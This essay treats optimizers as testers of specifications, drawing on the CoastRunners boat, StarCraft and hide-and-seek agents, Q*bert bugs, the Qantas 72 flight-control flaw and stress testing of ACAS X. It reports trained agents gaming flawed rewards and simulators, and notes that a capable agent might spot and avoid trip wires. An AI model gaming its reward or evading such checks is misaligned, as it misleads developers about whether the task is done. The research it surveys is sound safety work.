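# Optimizers as testers of specifications: which flaws they expose and which stay hidden

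## Requirements, rewards and the claim that optimizers test them

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do to serve its purpose. A specification is the written or programmed form of the requirements, which the builders work from. If the specification doesn't match the requirements, a system can follow it exactly and still do the wrong thing. The people who run the system may not find out for years, because the flaw shows only in situations that ordinary use seldom produces. Such a flaw is called latent until it causes a failure that someone notices.

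Developers of artificial intelligence find such flaws differently, because they train many of their systems with an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. If the measure gives the wrong behaviour too high a score, the optimizer tends to find that behaviour, and the developers see their mistake in what the system does. Most researchers treat this as a nuisance or a danger. Some have also seen a use in it, since a process that finds errors in a specification is, in effect, testing it.

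### Coding errors and requirements flaws

In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software researcher Michael Jackson distinguished two ways a computer system can do harm. In the first, a programming mistake makes the program do something its programmers didn't intend, and Jackson's example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the second, the hardware works and the program satisfies its specification, but the results are not what anyone intended. Jackson traced these failures to the requirements. The developers had not identified what the system needed to do, had worded it badly, or had reasoned from false beliefs about the world it would run in.

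False beliefs about the world matter because requirements concern the world and not the machine. A passenger wants the lift to stop level with the floor. The lift's computer has no direct access to the position of the car. It can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor, and the rest depends on how lifts behave. Jackson wrote the whole argument as an entailment:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, S for the specification of the machine, and R for the requirement. The line means that R follows from E and S. In Jackson's lift, S directs the computer to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch it off. E includes the facts that the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops within a quarter of an inch of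 the floor. If the car in a real shaft rises 12 inches after the motor stops, it ends up almost 4 inches too high, but a programmer who checks every line of code against S will find nothing wrong.

Ordinary testing has the same limit. A tester compares the program with its written requirements, so a program that correctly implements a flawed requirement passes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has studied software accidents for about forty years, made this point in a column in Communications of the ACM. She also traced virtually all such accidents to unsafe requirements.

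### The reward as a specification

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system, usually called an agent, tries actions in an environment, the real or simulated setting where it trains. It receives a number, called the reward, that depends on what happened. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Over many recorded attempts at the task, called rollouts, this produces a policy, which is what the agent does in each situation. Developers choose the reward and the environment, but they don't write the policy themselves.

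The reward therefore serves as a specification. The requirement may exist in a design document or only in the developers' heads, but the training process has access to neither. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the policy optimizes the reward the developers implemented, not the intent they imagined. A human programmer given a clumsy specification can often guess what the customer wanted, or ask, but an optimizer has only the reward value.

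The environment's rules are as much a part of the specification as the reward is, because developers of a trained system usually build or select the environment themselves, including its tasks, tools and grader (the program, model or person that turns behaviour into a score). Builders of a lift, by contrast, mostly have to work with the shaft as they find it. A developer who picks a reward infers that, given how the environment works, a policy that earns a lot of that reward will be doing the task. This is Jackson's entailment again, and a false belief about the environment breaks it, however sensible the reward looks.

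In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) counted the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote that a flawed reward usually calls for changing what earns reward, while a loosely built environment calls for fixing bugs or adding rules that the developers had left unstated. They conceded that the boundary between reward and environment flaws is fuzzy, because reward and environment specify the task jointly. The boundary does not exist for the agent, because a bug that yields reward is, in the words of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), "simply how the environment works".

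An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score through a flaw in the specification rather than by doing the intended task. Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, is earning reward through exploits.

Could a careful designer rule it out in advance? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition and reached a discouraging answer. They compared a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the designer manages to write down. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected total of proxy reward can never lower the expected total of true reward. One might hope that a rough but decent proxy would qualify. It almost never does, and the reason is geometric. A policy's expected total is a sum over every situation and action, each term being the reward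 there multiplied by how often the policy goes there:

expected total = Σ (reward for a situation and action) × (expected visits to it)

Any reward is thus linear in the visit counts. When two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some shift in the counts raises one and lowers the other. So if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank any policies differently can be unhackable only if one is constant, and a constant reward gives an optimizer nothing to learn from. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other, but not whether a particular training run will make that change.

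### A boat that never finished its race

The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent that the company trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

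The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and never finished the race. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

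In Jackson's terms, R was to finish the race and S was to collect the points the game awards. E was the unwritten belief that collecting points meant travelling along the course. Nothing in the account suggests a coding error. The game counted its points correctly, but E was false in one part of the map. Dharna and colleagues thought the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had lacked a lagoon. They concluded that one cannot judge a reward function without considering its environment.

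Accounts differ on where the points came from. Krakovna and colleagues described them as a shaping reward, a bonus that developers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, the developers used the game's existing score. If so, nobody at the company designed the faulty measure. The game was made for people, and OpenAI expected that the vast majority of them would still try to complete the course. The same scoring rule could work well enough for human players because they already understood that the aim was to finish.

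### The claim that optimizers test specifications

How long a flaw stays hidden depends on how often something triggers it. Suppose one use in a million triggers a certain flaw, and people use the system a thousand times a day. The first failure will take nearly three years on average, and whoever sees it may put it down to bad luck. An optimizer starts in much the same position, because its early attempts may be close to random and it has to find the flaw by chance. But triggering the flaw earns reward, and training makes the behavior that led to the reward more likely. Later attempts therefore trigger the flaw more often, until exploiting it becomes the optimizer's policy.

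In its strongest form, the claim is that ordinary use finds a flaw by chance, while an optimizer moves towards it, and moves faster the more excess reward the flaw gives. The exploit appears during training, when the developers can still change the reward and retrain at the expense of only some computing time. It comes with a recording that shows how to reproduce it. The search also doesn't depend on the designer's assumptions about the task, so it will try things that the designer, and any tester who thinks like the designer, would never have thought to check.

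Versions of this argument predate the current generation of AI. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search, in which a program breeds successive generations of candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. One group of anecdotes is headed "Unintended Debugging", and its stated benefit is that exploits reveal hidden faults in a simulation or in hardware "that would otherwise remain liabilities". Clark and Amodei ended their CoastRunners post by hoping that OpenAI's training software would help them quickly discover and address new failure modes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) goes further and treats a collection of labelled reward hacks as a record of specification failures. Besides asking whether an agent hacked, one can ask what the task left unspecified that made hacking the best response. The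 answers could help people who write requirements.

Optimizers are drawn to only one kind of grading error, however. The graders listed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) include models trained on human preferences, other AI models acting as judges, and programs that check an answer or run tests. Any of them can give a good score to wrong or unwanted work, which is a false pass, or a bad score to correct work, which is a false fail. In CoastRunners, the circling boat was a false pass, and a boat that raced straight to the finish and missed most of the targets would have been a false fail. Training pushes a policy towards false passes, so the exploit becomes frequent and conspicuous. Because training also pushes the policy away from false fails, the agent drops or never learns some correct behaviour, which leaves nothing conspicuous to reveal the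 error.

### What has to happen for the exposure to help

Exposing a flaw is useful only if it leads to a repair, which is a change to the reward, grader or environment that removes the flaw. For that to happen, the search has to reach the flaw, someone has to notice the exploit, and the change has to remove the exploit's cause.

Whether the search finds a flaw depends on the optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task, where a poorer one misses it and settles on something closer to the intended behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise predicts that a workable hack will become more probable as agents grow more complex and have more strategies available. A training run in which no exploit appears is therefore weak evidence that a specification is sound. It shows only that this optimizer,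 with this much training, did not settle on anything that scored higher than the intended task. Developers who try out a reward on a small model before training a large one may overestimate how thoroughly they have tested it.

Exploits can be hard to notice because they raise the number that developers are watching. The CoastRunners agent scored higher than a human player, but anyone who watched it play could see its burning boat going in circles. Developers need a second measure that the optimizer is not maximizing, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises them to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, uses one set of tests as the proxy and a held-out set to represent the true objective. It measures hacking by the difference between the results on the two sets.

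A second measure can miss exploits too. Wang and colleagues gave the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. Human judges can also miss exploits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but should not, and that set off an alarm if it does. It added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize and avoid them, and do something less obvious instead. An unnoticed exploit leaves developers worse off than a flaw the search never reached, because the exploit is already part of what the system does, while the flaw stays latent, as it would in ordinary software.

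Deleting the three targets in the lagoon would have ended that loop, but the agent would still have received no reward for finishing. A similar loop could have formed anywhere else that targets reappeared quickly enough. Rewarding progress around the course would address the cause more directly, although it would rely on new assumptions about the course. In its post, OpenAI proposed broader remedies: imitating human players, having people rate the agent's attempts, and learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It warned that these methods could also fail, for instance if the agent carried over a wrong lesson from one game to the next.

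How often repairs succeed was an open question at the time and has been contested since. The anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* include fixes that produced the intended behaviour and fixes after which the search found another loophole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning rewards from human feedback, held that better reward models can in principle solve misspecified rewards, but called it "arguably one of the biggest open questions" whether they can do so in practice. Wang and colleagues were more pessimistic. In their account, policies and graders adapt to each other during training, and the grader's blind spots often become stable when they should disappear.

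## An airliner's flight-control flaw and how search can find such flaws sooner

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again, less steeply. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

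The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced both drops to a faulty data unit and a flaw in the flight-control software (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The unit began sending false readings two minutes before the first drop. The software flaw had gone unnoticed since this family of aircraft entered service in 1992.

### How the computers read the angle of attack

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. While they do so, the pilot's stick has no effect. Three air data inertial reference units each supply a value for the angle.

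For most kinds of data, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so one wild value made no difference. Airbus's designers avoided this for the angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can be wrong together, which would make the middle value wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and compared all three to detect errors.

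The computers made this comparison 25 times a second. If one value differed too much from the middle value for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If value 1 or 2 differed too much even for a moment, they used the last good average instead of current readings for 1.2 seconds. They then took the average of values 1 and 2 at that instant. For that one sample, the 1-second rule still applied, but the computers did not otherwise check the values against each other or apply their usual limit on sudden changes.

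A false spike lasting less than 1 second would start the hold and end before the computers could reject the unit. If another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first, the computers accepted it as a true reading. Most other patterns of false data from one unit did little or no harm:

| False data from unit 1 or 2 | What the computers did | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Value jumps and stays wrong | Held the last good average, rejected the unit after 1 second | None |
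| Value drifts steadily away | The same, once the value had drifted far enough | Brief and very minor |
| One short spike | Held the last good average, then returned to current values | None |
| Two short spikes, the second present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first | Held the last good average, then accepted the second spike | Nose-down command |

Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulator. Unit 1 was reporting an angle of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 was reporting 2.3 degrees, so the computers acted on an average of about 26 degrees. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction, which was close to the most that the protections could command. The second spike needed to last only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold.

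The computers filtered out almost all of the many other spikes on that flight. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, when the spikes continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service.

### Specification or code?

The software did what its designers had specified. The ATSB found the nose-down commands consistent with the system's operating logic, so it examined how Airbus had developed that logic.

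The A330's protection against coding errors was of little use here. Each flight-control computer had two channels that checked each other's results, with software written by separate teams. A coding error by one team would probably have made the channels disagree, but both teams worked from the same specification and so implemented the same flaw. The channels did disagree on flight 72, but only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. That disagreement caused another computer with the same algorithm to take over from the first, and it commanded the second drop.

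The ATSB wrote that the flaw appeared to be "an example of incomplete requirements", but doubted that this label was very useful. The requirements specified acceptable behaviour if one angle-of-attack value ran away (kept rising or falling). The ATSB thought that requiring acceptable behaviour after any failure of a single unit wouldn't necessarily have led to more testing, because Airbus already believed that the algorithm met this broader standard. A requirement about repeated spikes would probably have worked better, but realistically only someone who already knew of the problem would have written it. The ATSB preferred to describe the error as a failure of the safety assessment and the other checks on the design.

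On either description, the error arose before anyone wrote the code. In Jackson's terms, the algorithm satisfied its requirement only if E held, and E included the assumption that one unit would not send frequent short spikes marked as valid data. Nobody had written this assumption down.

### Why the safety assessment missed it

Airbus introduced the flaw while repairing another one. The A330 and its sister type, the A340, at first used the smaller A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm to include the hold. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. For the same reason, it made the computers take a fresh value before they could begin another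 hold, but they did not check that value.

When Airbus then assessed the new design, its analysts foresaw the outcome, in which a false high angle made the computers push the nose down in a way the crew could not counteract. They classed this as "hazardous", a category for events that seriously injure or kill a relatively small proportion of the people on board. Certification guidance limited the probability of such an event to 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and Airbus set itself a target of 1 in a billion. The analysts found one way the event could happen, with two data units sending wrong values at the same time, and calculated that this was rarer than the target. They also considered runaway values and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

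The analysts had worked partly from lists of the ways each piece of equipment could fail. The manufacturer of the data unit had not listed repeated spikes, and neither it nor Airbus had seen them before. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The analysts also worked backwards from the bad outcome to its possible causes, a method that depends heavily on what the analyst can imagine.

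Airbus had simulators that let engineers feed false values into the flight-control system and watch the result. According to the ATSB, engineers normally choose such tests to confirm written requirements and check known kinds of failure, because no test programme can cover every pattern of input. The ATSB thought Airbus could probably have found the flaw by working through all types of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially when it switched between modes. It admitted this would be a large job for a whole flight-control system, but considered it easier to justify for a specific change to a small part of one.

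### The repair

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews how to switch off a data unit that behaved in this way. It revised the instructions twice by early January 2009. The second revision followed a similar failure on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. That aircraft did not pitch down. Its pilots followed the procedure and stopped the false air data, but the unit kept sending other false data.

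Airbus also changed the software to a new algorithm that had no 1.2-second hold and rejected a unit whose values oscillated. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and the European regulator certified later versions for all but one of the A330 and A340 models during 2011. According to the ATSB's safety-issue notice, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, incorrect data from any single unit does not affect the new design.

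After an accident exposed one weakness, Airbus looked for others like it by reviewing how the computers processed every other kind of data from these units. It found lesser weaknesses and corrected several. It also checked the A320 and A380 and changed its guidance for designers. Nobody could establish exactly why the data unit had failed, so the software repair protects the aircraft from the spikes without preventing them. Two of the conditions set out earlier for exposure to help, noticing the flaw and repairing it, were met with little trouble, and the delay came from waiting for something to trigger the flaw.

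### How long a fleet waits for one failure

The ATSB counted over 28 million flight hours for the A330 and A340, and flight 72 was the only known case of its kind. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) repeated the figure. The count runs to the end of 2009, more than a year after the accident, so the fleet had flown somewhat fewer hours when the flaw first showed.

One event in 28 million hours gives a rate, usually written λ, of about 3.6 in 100 million per hour. If the risk is the same in every hour, the chance of at least one event in t hours is

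1 − e^(−λt)

For a 95 percent chance of seeing the event, λt must be about 3, so t is about 3 × 28 million, or 84 million hours. A tester flying one aircraft day and night would need about 9,600 years. In the 28 million hours that the fleet flew, the chance of seeing the event was only about 63 percent. If the estimate is right, 16 years of service without an accident would not have been surprising.

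But an estimate from one event is very imprecise. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected events. Over 28 million hours, that means a true rate of anywhere from one event in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion. The 84 million hours could be as few as 15 million or as many as 3.3 billion. The ATSB noted that the observed rate was within the range recommended for hazardous events, between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour. The interval extends past both ends of that range, so the service record is compatible with the standard but can't establish that the aircraft met it.

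The risk also probably varied between aircraft, and most of the fleet may have faced almost none. At the end of 2008, about 44 percent of A330s and A340s carried the model of data unit that failed. The ATSB thought it likely that only a small number of those units were susceptible. One unit accounted for two of the three known failures, so the aircraft carrying it may have faced a good deal of risk.

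The accident was rare mainly because the unit failed in this way only three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. Once the spikes began on flight 72, the timing that triggered the flaw occurred within two minutes. Half an hour of spikes in 2006 did not produce that timing, so it was far from certain, but it was much more likely than one in millions. In a simulator, a tester can generate spikes without waiting for the unit to fail. Feeding the algorithm random short spikes for some hours of simulated flight would quite possibly have exposed the flaw in 1992.

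### Flaws that testing caught, and flaws that reached space

Some flawed requirements are found much sooner. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993), a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied 387 software errors from two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 209 of them, or 54 percent, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Of these, 87 came from Voyager and 122 from Galileo.

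Engineers found all 387 during integration and system testing, when they assembled the parts of a spacecraft and tested them together. The ATSB cited Lutz's study among its evidence that dangerous software faults in aerospace usually come from incomplete requirements, particularly about how systems interact and conditions that the software can't handle. Testing the assembled system can expose such gaps because it brings together parts whose designers made different assumptions. In December 1991, for example, an Airbus test flight exposed the first algorithm's weakness before any passenger flew on the aircraft.

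To learn how many errors testing missed, one has to look at what happened after launch. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied seven spacecraft to find changes to software requirements that followed from problems in flight. The cases in the journal version (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) came from an institutional database of anomaly reports. Galileo, launched in 1989, was one of the seven, so there are data on what came up later as well as on the 122 safety-related errors found in its testing.

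Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concluded that engineers of complicated, highly interactive systems are still learning what the software must do after it has been deployed. They objected to the common phrase "requirements elicitation" because it often implies that a good process can collect all the requirements early on. These studies cover different spacecraft and count different things, so they don't give a rate at which requirements flaws escape testing. They do show that testing catches some requirements flaws as well as coding errors, and that requirements flaws can be found without an accident.

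Better checklists might have caught more flaws, but checklists record problems that people have already thought of. The ATSB cited a later study by Lutz in which safety checklists improved the chances of detecting design problems, then searched a sample of manuals and checklists for one that would have helped with the A330. Many mentioned intermittent faults and the need to check input values, but none appeared to mention repeated spikes.

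### A tester that searches for near-collisions

Engineers can also use an optimizer to search for failures in a system that does not itself learn. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) did this for ACAS X, which warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its predecessor, TCAS, has been required on larger passenger aircraft in US airspace since the early 1990s. Lee and colleagues were on the team validating ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and they tested prototypes during development.

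ACAS X differs somewhat from conventional software. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) explains that it treats collision avoidance as a problem of deciding under uncertainty, whereas TCAS relies on rules of thumb. This difference did not affect the tests, because the team received a finished program that they could not see inside and that did not change in response to what happened.

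Lee and colleagues described testing as a sequential decision problem of the kind reinforcement learning works on, with states, actions, a reward and a probability for each next state. The agent in adaptive stress testing is the tester, whereas in the boat race it was the system OpenAI was training. The state is the whole simulated encounter, including the aircraft and the collision-avoidance program. The action is a disturbance, which can be anything in the encounter left to chance, such as the wind or the behaviour of another aircraft.

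The tester looks for a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Almost any system will fail if enough goes wrong at once. An oncoming car can always swerve into a driver's lane at the last moment, and nobody learns much from a crash that no driver could have avoided. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure. If p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s, they maximized the product of these probabilities along the path, on the condition that the path ends in a near mid-air collision.

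The tester's reward has three parts:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in a near-collision
- −d, if it ends without one, where d measures how far the aircraft were from a near-collision
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step

The last part deducts points for unlikely events. With natural logarithms, it deducts about 2.3 points for a disturbance with a 1 in 10 chance and about 6.9 for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the smallest total deduction is the most likely one. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty for missing is large enough, the tester first learns to cause a near-collision and then searches for more likely ways to cause it.

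Even before the tester has found a failure, it can use the miss distance d to tell which encounters brought the aircraft closer together and try variations on those. Without d, every harmless encounter would earn the same penalty, whether the aircraft passed a mile apart or only just avoided each other.

Because the prototype kept its internal state hidden, the tester could not set up a situation directly. Instead it chose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the tester could return to any promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences tried so far. At each branching point the method either adds a new seed or picks the known seed with the highest value of

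Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the average total reward after choosing this seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the tester has chosen this seed, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for seeds the tester has seldom tried, which keeps the tester from settling too early on the first thing that works. The result is a list of seeds that developers can use to replay the failure exactly, as often as they like.

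The usual alternative is random simulation, which draws disturbances according to their probabilities and then checks whether anything went wrong. Suppose a near-collision needs ten particular disturbances in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Random simulation would produce it about once in 10 billion encounters. A search that could tell after every step whether it had found the right disturbance would need about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Real searches do worse, because the miss distance is known only at the end of an encounter and may be a poor guide. They still have an advantage because, as Lee and colleagues explained, random simulation does nothing to steer towards failure and so can need a very large number of runs to reach a rare one.

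They searched two- and three-aircraft encounters for the most likely near-collisions and reported the results to the ACAS X development team to inform the system's design and risk assessment. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, using a version of the method that runs two simulators side by side and rewards the tester when the new system fails and the old one does not. Such cases are even rarer than ordinary failures, and so harder to find at random. Engineers can use the same comparison to check whether a new version of a program has a weakness that the old version lacked.

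That is what happened to the A330 in 1991. The ATSB found that the spikes would not have significantly affected the A320, because the A320's algorithm had no hold. A search for inputs that upset the new algorithm but not the old one would have targeted this kind of flaw.

Such a search might have found the two spikes. Airbus's analysts had already named the failure to look for, and spikes were known to occur, so a reasonable model of disturbances would have given them some probability, even without assuming they were frequent. The search would have reported the most likely path to an unwanted nose-down command, and two spikes from one unit may well have been more likely than two units failing together, the only path the analysts had found. But the first spike alone did not move the aircraft, so a search guided by how far the nose had dropped would have had almost no guidance until both spikes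 were in place. The test's designers would have had to measure something closer to the algorithm, such as the angle the computers were using.

The A330's software and ACAS X were both finished programs that did not learn from their tests. But ACAS X was searched for failures before it entered service, while the A330's flaw came to light only when a data unit failed. A trained system is no better protected than the A330's software if the search for its flaws stops when training ends.

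Users of adaptive stress testing must define in advance what counts as a failure and which disturbances are possible, and the method can find nothing outside those definitions. Reward hacking does not have this limit. The CoastRunners agent found its lagoon although nobody had defined circling there as a failure. Lee and colleagues also noted that methods like adaptive stress testing generally can't prove that no failures exist.

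## Game-playing agents that exposed flawed rewards and simulators

Researchers often train agents on games because simulated games cost little to run and can run faster than real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a standard test of whether separate agents can learn to cooperate, built from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and sees only what is near it. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written program, controls the enemy army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. The requirement was to win as many battles as possible.

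Agents in the SMAC benchmark found at least two exploits. Mikayel Samvelyan and Jakob Foerster, who both worked on SMAC, described them for the collection *AI Finds A Way*.

### Damage that paid twice

An agent rewarded only for winning learns little while it keeps losing. The SMAC team therefore also rewarded agents for inflicting damage, counting both the health and the shield points that enemy units lost. But units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back when nobody is hitting them. According to Samvelyan, the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, repeatedly letting the shields recover and then shooting them down again.

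The benchmark's scoring formula shows why this paid. As *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains it, the total reward for a battle is

20 × (health and shield points removed) / (all enemy health and shield points + bonuses)

The total should therefore lie between 0 and 20, but only if the enemy can lose each point just once. If the enemy army has 1,000 points, destroying it directly earns 20, ignoring bonuses. If the agents first let 50 shield points grow back 20 times, they remove 2,000 points in total and earn 40.

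Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for this exploit but do not describe it. The default reward that Samvelyan and colleagues published also includes points for kills and a bonus for winning, which would both increase the incentive to finish a battle. It is unclear whether either was the patch. In 2023, *SMAClite* still warned that total rewards could exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. The patch may have made the cycle less rewarding than winning, but it apparently did not stop agents from being rewarded twice for the same shield.

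### Leaving the fight to the built-in AI

The team also trained agents without the rewards for damage. The published version of this option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is very close to the requirement. Foerster recalled that the rewards went up and the team thought training was going as planned, until they looked at the agents' behavior and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Once they left that area, the simulator handed the units back to the built-in AI, which was fairly competent and fought the battle for them.

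The agents' side really was winning, so the reward was not at fault. The flaw was in the simulator, whose rules broke the developers' assumption that the agents would be in command throughout the battle. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. A reward penalty for leaving would have worked only if it outweighed the benefit of winning that way, and the handover would still have been available.

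The order of the two exploits is unclear from the accounts. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the control area after the team had patched the shield exploit. Foerster placed this behavior in "the first experiments" without reward shaping (the extra rewards for damage). He may have meant the earliest experiments of all, or only the earliest without shaping. In either case, agents rewarded only for winning gain nothing by letting shields regrow, so they did not leave the control area to get around the shield patch.

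### Hide-and-seek after the first repair

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents (2020) found new exploits after a repair to their environment. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders, who had a head start, earned reward for staying hidden, and the seekers earned reward for finding them. The first version of the playground had no edge, and the hiders always won by grabbing a wall and running backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

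The researchers enclosed the playground with walls and penalized agents that got outside, based on how far they went. For a while training went as they had hoped. The hiders blocked the entrances to rooms with boxes and locked them in place, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, jump onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it.

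The hiders' exploit depended on the first repair. The ramp had to pass through a wall at the edge of the playground, and the new penalty applied to agents that left, not to objects. Box surfing used a fault in how agents moved that was probably there from the start, but it became worth learning only after the hiders had built good shelters and locked the ramps. When two teams learn against each other, different exploits become useful as the opponents improve, so a new one can appear after a long period without any. Dharna and colleagues report no repair for either of the later exploits.

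### A new bug in an old game

Q*bert is an arcade game from the early 1980s in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used the Atari version and seven other games to test evolution strategies, a simple kind of evolutionary search from the 1970s. The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each round, the search made 798 copies of θ, changed each one by a random amount σε, and had each copy play one game. It then moved θ towards the 50 copies with the highest scores:

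new θ = old θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random change that led to the best score, ε₂ the second best, and so on. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for better scores, and σ sets the size of the changes.

The search found two bugs in the game. In one, which players already knew about, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but did not deduct a life, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely. The other, previously unknown, appeared after the agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves. The game failed to advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent rapidly gained a huge number of points. The same thing has since happened on an original Atari console, so the fault was in the game itself, not the researchers' copy.

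Each training run lasted ten hours on 400 processors. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report this as "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They made three runs at the main setting and tested each final policy on 30 games. One run averaged 263,242 points, but the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. When tested no more than two hours into training, none of the runs averaged more than 8,000. The researchers do not report which run used which bug.

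Even the best run had erratic scores. Their spread, 433,050, was larger than their average, although the test games differed only in a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start. The agent evidently could not carry out its exploit every time.

Three runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how easily a developer could miss such a flaw. If each run had a one in three chance of producing the giant score, a developer who ran the search three times would still miss it about 30 percent of the time. The search also stalled in other games. In Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until the oxygen ran out.

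Still, a few hours of search found a bug that no player was known to have found in decades. The discovery came too late to help the game's designers. In their results table comparing algorithms, the researchers included the resulting score of 263,242 points alongside the ordinary scores.

### Why the researchers noticed

As in the boat race, the scores did not reveal these exploits, and the researchers found them by watching the agents play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues inspected their agents' games by eye, and Foerster's team had trusted its rising rewards until it looked at the battles. Nobody needed special knowledge to object to a soldier that left the battlefield instead of learning to fight, or a hider that ran away forever instead of playing hide-and-seek.

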